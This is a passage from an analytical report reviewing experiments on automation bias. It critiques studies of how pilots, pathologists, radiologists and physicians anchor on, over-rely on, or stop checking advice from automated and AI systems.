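The false-fire trials had no group of pilots flying without the alert system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included an unaided group in an experiment with students, published in 1999. In *Automation*, her final report on a NASA research project, Skitka describes how 80 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond and which button to press.

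The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times when it should have spoken up and gave a wrong instruction six times. These are the results, with percentages worked out from Skitka's averages:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 94% | 82% |
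| Events missed when the aid was silent | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct responses over all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy as 65% on the events where the aid was silent. But the group missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which is an accuracy of 59%, and Aviation Today also reports a 41% error rate. The 65% may have come from the results on commission errors.

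People without the aid missed almost none of these events, so the others clearly had the means to notice them. The omission errors therefore count as over-reliance, even though the aid improved performance overall. They are also hard to blame on anchoring or confirmation bias, because a silent aid offers no answer to anchor on or confirm. (A person could treat silence as a report that all is well, but then they would still have to ignore a gauge in the red.)

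Complacency is a better explanation. The joystick needed constant attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. On average, students thought the aid had alerted them to 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated opinion of it does not seem to have been the cause.

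Students who felt that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The correlation with commission errors was strong (0.66), but the students reported this feeling after the flights and may have been explaining their own mistakes.

Commission errors are harder to interpret, because someone who follows a wrong instruction may have ignored the gauges or read them and trusted the aid more. Skitka tried to distinguish these possibilities using written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that a computer reported a fire in their first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, each with a stated reliability for the computer and the gauges.

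On average, the students sided with the computer no more often than its reliability warranted, which suggests that they did not discount the gauges in its favour. They scored 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Another 130 students, who read similar stories about a car or a nuclear reactor, also averaged close to zero. Failing to check the gauges is essentially premature closure, and Skitka concluded that it was the main cause of commission errors in the simulator.

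That may be right, but the scenarios differ greatly from the task they are meant to explain. The students had no joystick to handle or ambiguous information to interpret, and they were told exactly how far to trust each source. The average for the engine story also hid differences between people, because some consistently preferred the computer and others the gauges. The nurse at the dispensing cabinet knew about the conflicting record and still trusted the display, so at least some people do discount what they have seen. A record of where the simulator participants looked would have been much better evidence.

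In the car and reactor scenarios, only one source indicated a need for action, and students tended to follow that source, whichever it was. The average was 0.36 in the computer's favour when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor, and 0.38 in the gauges' favour when the gauges indicated a shutdown. This suggests another possible explanation for the false-fire trials, where the message indicated a need for action and the other instruments didn't. Some of those pilots might have shut down the engine just as quickly if a single gauge had wrongly indicated a fire.

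### A second pair of eyes

Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first missed. In the experiment, 144 students did a shorter version of the same task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to watch the display and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

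Overall, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either type of error. The report doesn't give separate averages for pairs and individuals, so a modest benefit from working in pairs could have gone unnoticed, especially as the experiment also varied the training and the display.

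But a large benefit seems unlikely. If each person misses about 30% of silent failures and two people's lapses are independent, both should miss the same failure only 9% of the time. A drop from 30% to 9% would probably have shown up in the results. Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work, may explain why it didn't. The multiplication problems probably contributed too. And both students were watching the same aid, so its silence could mislead both of them.

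The experiment does not test diagnosis momentum, because neither student received a label that the other had already accepted. It also leaves out rank, which might discourage a first officer from contradicting a captain in a real cockpit. Skitka mentions a companion simulation in which crews of trained pilots still made these errors, but it did not include pilots flying alone for comparison.

### Students, stakes and newer systems

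I doubt that testing students instead of pilots matters much for the omission errors. The task only required people to notice a pointer in a red zone, and students without the aid noticed it 97% of the time.

Expertise may not protect much either. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance, although a study of 30 pilots could have missed a weak one. Phantom memory depends on knowing what an engine fire looks like, so experts may be more prone to it than students.

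The effect of simulated stakes is harder to guess. A crew with passengers on board has more reason to check an alarm, but also more reason to act quickly in case it is real. The automation also failed far more often than anyone would tolerate in a real cockpit, with Skitka's aid going wrong 12 times in little more than an hour. People tend to catch fewer errors from a system that is usually right, so more people might miss a rarer failure. The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often real crews make such mistakes.

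These experiments are an even poorer guide to how pilots would treat a modern AI system that recommends a diversion or diagnoses a fault. The aids they tested gave a short message or drew a line on a map, and none could answer a pilot's questions or argue for its advice. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and still described research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited. The older findings are good reason to expect some over-reliance on AI advice, but they cannot show how much or which bias would cause it.

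A good first experiment would be to repeat the San Antonio flight with an AI adviser. Every pilot could receive the same poor route, half of them before looking at the weather and half after, while the simulator logged each map they opened. Comparing the two groups would test for anchoring, and the logs could be used to test for premature closure by checking whether pilots stopped looking for information too soon.

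## Experiments on the machine's answer as an anchor

In most of the simulator experiments, nobody recorded what the pilots thought before they saw the automated advice. Experiments on advice-taking often record a first estimate, which makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who thinks that 30% of the cells in an image are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 44% has moved 14 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.7. A high weight is not in itself an error, because its effect on accuracy depends on the true figure. If 48% of the cells are cancerous, the advice has cut the pathologist's error from 18 points to 4, but if 28% are, it has raised the error from 2 points to 16.

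The formula works poorly when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 49%, sees 50% and ends at 52% has a weight of 3, and for someone who starts at 50% the weight is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. One alternative divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left to the advice, which gives a score between 0 and 1. But this score ignores direction. A pathologist who starts at 30%, sees 50% and moves to 35% scores 0.25, and so does one who moves away from the advice to 20%.

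### Pathologists with an AI estimate

Rosbach and colleagues applied these measures to 28 people who work in pathology, including 25 pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did the same two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

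With the AI, participants' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the 10-second countdown. The researchers used a regression to find the weighted mix of first estimate and AI estimate that best predicted the final one. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

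Rosbach and colleagues also counted changes that mattered clinically. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 560 judgments made with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38 (negative consultations).

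Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29 even though average accuracy improved. This can happen because the count ignores any change that does not cross the line, such as a move from 70% to 50% when the truth is 45%. The gap between 38 and 29 could also easily be due to chance. The negative consultations make up about 7% of all the judgments. To find how often people gave in to wrong advice, one would have to divide instead by the number of times a participant had been right and the AI wrong.

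There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but a difference of this size is weak evidence when there are so few cases and the errors vary so much.

### Whether the pathologists anchored

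Rosbach and colleagues describe the AI's weight of 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect. Strictly, anchoring means that an answer has more influence because it came first. The participants had judged every image before they saw any advice, so one could argue that their own estimate was the anchor. Those estimates seem unlikely to have mattered much, because few people would remember 20 percentages for two weeks. In the second round, the AI's number was probably the first one in their minds. But every participant saw it at the same stage, so the experiment cannot show whether presenting it earlier or later would have changed its influence.

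A more basic problem with the weights is that no group repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate the same thing twice rarely give the same answer. If the pathologists and the AI are equally accurate, and a pathologist's errors in the two rounds are unrelated, then the first estimate and the AI's estimate predict the second estimate equally well, because all three track the true percentage. The regression could then give the AI a weight of up to 0.5 even if no pathologist had seen its estimate. If the pathologists' errors in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.5, the weight could still reach 0.25.

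The same problem affects the comparison between good and bad advice. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference may reflect good judgment about when to trust the AI. But a participant whose first estimate was unusually bad would probably have done better on a second look anyway, and so moved towards a good AI estimate without any help from it.

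The effect of time pressure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. First estimates made under the countdown had about 13% more error. A less reliable first estimate predicts the final one less well, which by itself increases the AI's weight in the regression. It would also be sensible for a rushed pathologist to rely more on the AI.

More experienced participants scored lower on the 0-to-1 measure of reliance, by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that experts trust their own judgment more. Experts may also score lower because they are more consistent, since the measure counts any change between rounds as reliance.

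The AI probably influenced the participants, since their accuracy improved most when they were rushed, and practice seems a poor explanation for that. How much it influenced them is unclear. A record of what each participant thought immediately before seeing the advice would have helped measure this, as would a group that saw the advice only after answering.

### Showing the advice before or after

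*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Some received the support before making a judgment and others afterwards, and incorrect support affected their judgments. Results from experts are more relevant to medicine, because experts have their own ways of reading a case.

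Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. The AI gave a percentage for each finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%.

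Radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately agreed with 91% of them, compared with 89% for those who gave their own answers first. The gap is small because most findings were absent and everyone agreed on that. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the agreement rates were 71% and 65%.

An AI score of 61% is hardly stronger evidence than one of 59%, but only the first comes with a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 60% and 48% of those that scored just over. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. They had formed almost all of their answers without seeing any triangles, so their smaller increase mostly reflects real differences between the findings. The extra increase in the first group is good evidence that the triangle itself influenced them.

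The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Their final answers were therefore close to what they would have said without any AI, which provides the comparison that Rosbach and colleagues lacked. After seeing the advice, they added 47 of the roughly 1,160 findings the AI had flagged, which raised the share of flagged findings they reported from about 61% to 65%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, advice given at the start raised that share by about 10 points from the same baseline.

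The same advice had more influence when it came earlier, which is anchoring by the test set out at the beginning of this report. The radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once may have given them too much weight, or those who answered first may have stuck to their own answers, either because they had committed themselves or because reopening a finished case is tedious. An extra group that studied each X-ray for a couple of minutes before seeing the AI's answer, without recording one of their own, could help to separate these explanations.

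Fogliato and colleagues also measured accuracy, judging the answers against a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The AI was 94% accurate, the radiologists who saw its answers at once were 91% accurate, and those who first gave their own answers were 90% accurate. These figures are little help in settling the question, because only 7% of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

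A more useful comparison covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its answer at once were 96% accurate, and those who gave their own answer first were 94% accurate. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Anchoring on the AI would produce this pattern, but with 19 radiologists the 4-point loss could easily be due to chance.

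The effect was also concentrated in less urgent findings, where it could do least harm. The two groups reported 76% and 65% of the less urgent findings that the AI had flagged, and 67% and 65% of those that needed immediate care. The radiologists may have looked harder when an animal's life could depend on the answer. Those who saw the AI's results at once also asked for a colleague's opinion more often when they reported something that the AI had not flagged (11% of the time, compared with 6%), so they seem to have taken the disagreement as a reason for doubt.

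Earlier experiments with lay people gave mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found that people predicted slightly better when they had to answer before seeing the algorithm's prediction, another found no difference, and a third found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice.

*From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of ChatGPT customised to work with clinicians on diagnostic cases. The trial did not find a clear difference in doctors' overall performance between the AI giving its opinion first and giving it second. Life.hu, a Hungarian news site, reports that the trial involved 70 doctors in the United States, who averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second. Doctors with conventional resources averaged 75%. After adjustment for differences between cases and participants, the gains over conventional resources were 9.9 points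 for AI first and 6.8 for AI second.

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The result is compatible with an advantage of up to about 8 points for AI first or about 2 points for AI second. Even a precise estimate would not have shown whether anchoring occurred. If the AI is usually right, anchoring on it raises the average score and does harm only in the cases where the AI is wrong. A test for anchoring would have to report those cases separately.

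### Giving people more time

If people anchor on a machine's answer because moving away from it takes effort, they should move further when they have longer to think. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020). Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view.

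The researchers reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight of the students. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence that time reduces anchoring. But people also need time to read ten facts and work out what they imply. Someone with 10 seconds might follow the AI because they have not yet formed their own view, in which case they make little or no adjustment. A group that made the same predictions without the AI at each time limit would have shown how much of the improvement came from having more time to read.

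There is also a question about whether agreement with the AI measures anchoring at all, which Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, raises about this study. Rastogi and colleagues justify the measure with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An unbiased person has all three exponents equal to 1. The researchers define anchoring as β greater than 1, which gives the AI too much weight, and confirmation bias as γ greater than 1, which gives the person's prior belief too much weight. Since multiplication gives the same result in any order, β describes excessive trust in the AI whether its answer comes first or last.

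The formula also sets a demanding standard for calling someone biased. An AI that is right 85% of the time has odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of its answer. The researchers chose the eight false predictions from cases in which their own model gave the correct answer a 60% to 80% chance, or odds between 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. A participant whose estimates from the facts matched the model's, who believed the 85% figure and who applied the formula without bias should have accepted every false prediction. By that standard, even the participants with only 10 seconds trusted the AI too little.

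A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that worked without the AI. The researchers hid three of the ten facts from the AI so that participants had information it lacked. They then tested a remedy that gave participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows accuracy overall and on the cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

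| Condition | All cases | AI wrong, low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was 60% accurate. Its advice clearly changed people's answers. Participants with 25 seconds for a case were right 61.8% of the time without the AI and 37.5% of the time when its advice was misleading. They could do better without it, so this counts as over-reliance under the definition used here, although the false claim that the AI was 85% accurate was partly responsible.

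Extra time helped very little. People with 25 seconds scored only about 1 point higher on these cases than people with 18, whereas the expected difference, based on the first experiment, was 7 or 8 points. Telling people that the AI had low confidence seems to have helped more, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The remedy did not significantly improve accuracy over all the cases. It may even have backfired when the AI had high confidence, because participants who got less time for these cases without knowing why agreed with the AI less often than those in the other groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending so long on the AI's worst cases made people distrust it in general.

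### First impressions of a system

People can also anchor on an early impression of how good a machine is, which affects how they treat its later answers. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using an AI that explains its answers. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw the system's strengths early were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses early relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated what the system could do.

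This resembles the person in Rabin and Schrag's model, who interprets later evidence in light of an early belief. But it could also be ordinary learning, since someone who has seen only successes has reason to trust the system and would be biased only if that trust persisted after a fair number of failures. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to track reliance until everyone had seen the same record of successes and failures, then check whether the groups' reliance converged.

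After each X-ray, Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists whether the AI had been useful. Those who saw its answers at once said yes for 36% of the images, compared with 17% for those who answered first. The gap grew from under 10 points over the first five images to as much as 30 over the last five, even though everyone had seen the same AI output. Radiologists who have already answered may think poorly of even a good system, because its advice adds little when it agrees with them and can look like a mistake when it disagrees.

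### An AI result and a dipstick result

These experiments show that a machine's answer can influence people, but not whether it influences them more because it comes from a machine. One way to test this is to keep the information the same and change its label. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, did this with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. The physicians read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, and gave their diagnosis and treatment before and after receiving a test result. Some were told that the result was an AI prediction, and others that it came from a dipstick, a paper strip doctors commonly use to test urine. The stated accuracy was the same for both.

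In this setting, physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when a result was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a dipstick. For example, if a dipstick result would have raised a physician's estimate from 40% to 60%, the same result from an AI would have raised it to only about 52%.

About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. If they had ignored it completely, and the rest had responded to it exactly as others did to the dipstick, the average response to the AI would have been 33% lower than to the dipstick, which is most of the observed difference. The other two thirds may therefore have trusted the AI almost as much as a dipstick. Administrative records showed that the physicians who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but that their clinical practice and prescribing were otherwise similar.

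Doctors have used dipsticks for years, and a dipstick reacts to something in the patient's urine, so the physicians may have been wary of an unfamiliar test rather than of machines. People sometimes give machine advice more weight than advice from other people. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 for advice from algorithms in one set of experiments and 0.54 for AI advice to general practitioners on cancer risk, compared with the usual weight of roughly 0.3 for advice in general. The comparison is rough because the tasks and advisers differed.

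The Danish physicians misused the AI despite being sceptical of it. Those who used it treated positive and negative results as equally informative, when they were not. For example, the sepsis alarm described earlier multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8 when it sounds but divides them by only 4.5 when it stays silent. Like the reviewer who counted the sepsis alarm twice, the physicians also failed to allow for the overlap when they saw the AI's result alongside another that repeated the same information. Huang and colleagues found that these mistakes led to more antibiotic prescriptions with the AI, even though the physicians had given its results less weight on average.

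## Experiments on stopping the search and favouring agreeing evidence

After seeing a machine's answer, people still have to decide how much more evidence to examine and how to interpret it. People show premature closure when they stop searching too soon, and confirmation bias when they favour evidence that agrees with what they already believe. The most useful experiments therefore record the search as well as the final answer, for example by timing people or tracking which patients they choose to treat.

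### Misleading clues in medical cases

Some of the most direct evidence on premature closure comes from experiments that did not involve automated decision support. Al Essa, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues gave medical students in the United Arab Emirates cases to diagnose, some of which included believable but distracting information. According to UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026), students made more errors, processed the case less thoroughly and spent less time on it when the distracting information came early. They did not spend less time when it came later.

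Premature closure would produce this pattern, because an early clue would give students an answer before they had read much else, and they would hurry through the rest. But time is only a rough measure of how thoroughly a student searched. A student who reads quickly may still take in a contrary finding and dismiss it, which would be a different mistake.

Residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) reacted differently in an experiment that Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*. The researchers first tested whether 68 residents at two Dutch hospitals knew which findings distinguish each of six diseases from diseases that look like it. A week later, the residents diagnosed six cases, three of which had a prominent misleading feature near the start. They spent more time on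 those three and were less confident, so they don't seem to have stopped searching early.

In cases with a misleading feature, residents who had scored higher on the knowledge test were misled less often than the others. They took about as long and were about as confident, so the extra time did not explain the difference. The two groups did similarly well on cases without a misleading feature, so general ability is unlikely to explain it either.

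Mamede and colleagues measured residents' knowledge rather than assigning it, so something else about the better-informed residents could have protected them. An earlier experiment makes it more plausible that the knowledge itself did. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned 91 Brazilian residents to practise comparing either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. After seeing a case of one disease, residents without the relevant practice were twice as likely as those with it to misdiagnose a similar case as the same disease. This mistake comes from remembering a recent case, while the mistake in the later study came from an early clue, but knowing how to tell the diseases apart helped with both.

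If this carries over to machine advice, a doctor who knows what separates atrial fibrillation from a harmless irregular rhythm should resist a wrong printed reading better than one who merely looks at the tracing for longer. It would also help explain why extra seconds did so little for the online workers in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment. But a misleading symptom is a fact about the patient that happens to suggest the wrong diagnosis, whereas a machine's answer is a finished conclusion, often from a system with a good record. A doctor has less reason to work through the case when a person or machine appears to have done so already.

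### When checking takes effort or knowledge

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with a system that sometimes failed to warn of a mistake and sometimes gave a false warning. They made both omission and commission errors. Harder tasks and interruptions had no effect on how many, although one would expect busy people to make more because they have less time to check. The researchers concluded that the key is for clinicians to verify whether the system is right, and added that attempts to help them do so had had little success.

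*Check the box!*, a study of software that screens job applicants, also links the quality of decisions to how intensively people verified the output. That link doesn't mean more checking would help everyone, since careful people may both check more and judge better. It also doesn't show what makes checking hard. Sometimes the work is tedious, and sometimes the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognise a mistake.

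The 2,784 people who reviewed greenhouse gas figures for Beck and colleagues faced both problems. The researchers planted several kinds of error in the suggested figures. Reviewers caught 82% of the simplest errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of real figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

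The low figure may reflect lack of knowledge as well as deference, and accepting a wrong figure for lack of knowledge is not over-reliance. Lack of knowledge can also make people reject good advice. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that emissions from electricity can be counted in two ways, and only 21% of reviewers got that table right.

Effort had a smaller effect. Reviewers who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, right or wrong.

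Premature closure could cause this, because someone who accepts a suggestion without looking will never reject a good one. It could also happen if reviewers check the table, suspect a mistake and decide that finding the right figure is too much trouble. The timings do not favour premature closure, since reviewers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

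Beck and colleagues also tested whether early impressions affect later checking. For half of the reviewers, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how reviewers treated the next seven suggestions. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who saw a system's strengths early made more errors. One possible reason for the difference is that Beck's reviewers could form a bad impression only from errors they noticed, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to form one.

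### A false label that creates its own evidence

A doctor who acts on machine advice partly determines what evidence turns up next, unlike the reviewers of emissions tables, who could not change what the tables contained. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied this situation in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited 120 physicians through an online survey platform and kept the 105 who answered the control questions correctly. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

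The labels were false. In each group, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, so these outcomes were their only way to check the AI. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues count 50 as the correct rating, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

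| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, effective drug | 89% | 56% |
| Average rating, effective drug (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Patients treated, useless drug | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating, useless drug (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the AI's label look true. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the recovery rates in the experiment, about 65% of the first group would get better, compared with 48% of the second. A physician who compared only these percentages would conclude that the AI was right, although the whole difference came from treating more patients in the first group.

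To avoid this mistake, a physician has to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. Treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups, and so did untreated patients. Measuring the drug's benefit also requires some untreated patients, and the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients without it. The physicians followed the positive test strategy described earlier, giving the drug where they expected it to work, so they learned little about what would have happened without it.

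The useless drug misled people in a slightly different way. Treating more patients did not make more of them recover, so the two groups would have done equally well overall. But the typical physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, and only about 8 of the others. Someone who counts these recoveries without asking how many patients would have recovered anyway will develop what psychologists call an illusion of causality, believing that the drug works and that it works best in the group they treated most.

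Consistent with this, physicians who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients rated the drug as more effective for them. The correlation was 0.40 with the effective drug and 0.57 with the useless one. For the "highly sensitive" patients, the correlations were weaker (0.15 and 0.23). The causation could run the other way, since a physician who comes to believe in a drug will prescribe it more. Researchers could test this by choosing the treatments themselves and showing every physician equal numbers of treated patients in each group. If the label still changed the ratings, the physicians would be misinterpreting the evidence, not just collecting it badly.

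Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. This may be too harsh for the effective drug, because 60 patients provide weaker evidence than one might expect. Even if the labels mean nothing, a typical physician has about a one in six chance of seeing treated patients' recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points or more between the groups. A physician who began by trusting the AI therefore had no decisive reason to stop. The rating for the "low sensitivity" patients was also almost exactly right.

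The ratings of the useless drug are much harder to defend. The typical physician saw about 35 patients take it and 25 go without, and the two sets recovered at the same rate on average. Some physicians may have misunderstood the scale and reported how many treated patients got better. That would explain a rating near 70, but not why they gave the other group a rating 20 points lower.

AI's role in this result is less clear. Neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the effective drug, whereas attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance in the emissions task. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, in a study that did not present the labels as an AI's work. A label from any source that people trust might have the same effect. In a real clinic, doctors would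 also know the patient's history and whether anyone had validated the system, so they might have more reasons to question it.

### When the machine repeats the reviewer's mistake

A machine's advice can also make people more confident in a mistake they have already made on their own. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. The experiment appears to be the same one as in the pathology study in the previous section, where participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells first alone and later with an AI.

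Rosbach and colleagues selected cases in which the participant's first and final estimates were both off by more than five points. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 in predicting the final answer and the participant's had a weight of 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their first one, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24. The researchers conclude that AI estimates close to participants' mistaken ones triggered confirmation bias.

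However, the two sets of cases are not comparable. For the nearby advice, the researchers kept a case only if the AI was also off by more than five points and the first, AI and final estimates all erred in the same direction. They did not apply these conditions to the distant advice. Choosing cases partly by the final estimate, which the analysis is meant to explain, can create a link between that estimate and the AI's. A regression also has little basis for separating the influence of two estimates that are within 15 points of each other.

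Even if the difference is real, it may be sensible for pathologists to discount AI advice that is far from their own estimate, because the AI did well on only about half of the images. Suppose the AI's typical error is 3 points on those images and 30 on the others, while a pathologist's is 15 on all of them. Assuming bell-shaped errors, if the two estimates differ by 5 points, there is about a 68% chance that the image is one on which the AI does well. If they differ by 40 points, the chance is only 13%. A pathologist who trusts the AI less when the estimates are far apart could therefore be using their own reading to judge whether the AI has failed. The same reasoning would justify more confidence when the estimates agree.

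This policy fails when the pathologist and the AI make the same mistake for the same reason, such as mistaking inflamed cells for tumour cells. Their agreement then adds almost no evidence, like the second opinion from the supervisor who just followed the sepsis alarm. To show that people overvalue such agreement, a researcher would need to know how much reason they had to expect shared mistakes.

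Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias but report that it reduced it. They measured the bias by how much further the final estimate was from the AI's for each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's. This was 0.65 points without a countdown and 0.56 with one. But a person who always moves 35% of the way to the AI's estimate would also produce a figure of 0.65, without favouring agreement. The lower figure could just mean that rushed participants gave the AI more weight in general. Rosbach and colleagues suggest something similar, that automation bias dominates when time is short.

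### Listening to doctors as they decide

It is hard to tell from numbers like these what people were thinking. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 47 novice physicians, who were medical students and doctors with at most a year of clinical experience, to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition. They judged one lung scan without help and then two with a supposed AI, which was right about one patient and wrong about the other. The scan and a table of estimated lung measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

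The novices were right 77% of the time without help, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice. The researchers judged from the novices' comments that 36 of the 44 who noticed the incorrect advice had started with the right diagnosis. Only 24 of the 44 finished with it, so at least 12 of the 36, or one in three, abandoned a correct answer. These changes are called negative consultations.

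That rate depends on how the researchers interpreted each novice's first view. Because the advice was on the screen from the start, some novices who seemed to begin with the wrong diagnosis may have taken it from the AI. Jussupow and colleagues describe two kinds of confirmation. Some people examined the scan and the measurements, reached a diagnosis and grew more confident when the AI agreed. The AI's advice strongly influenced others as they formed their diagnosis. The advice could act as an anchor only for this second group.

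Jussupow and colleagues trace many of the wrong decisions to failures in how people monitor and control their own thinking (metacognition). Some novices relied on beliefs about themselves or the system instead of the data, and others searched too superficially. One said it would be stupid not to believe the system, because it had learned the task. Another tried not to look at the advice, to avoid distraction. The first remark sounds like ordinary trust, which can be explained without any of the four diagnostic biases.

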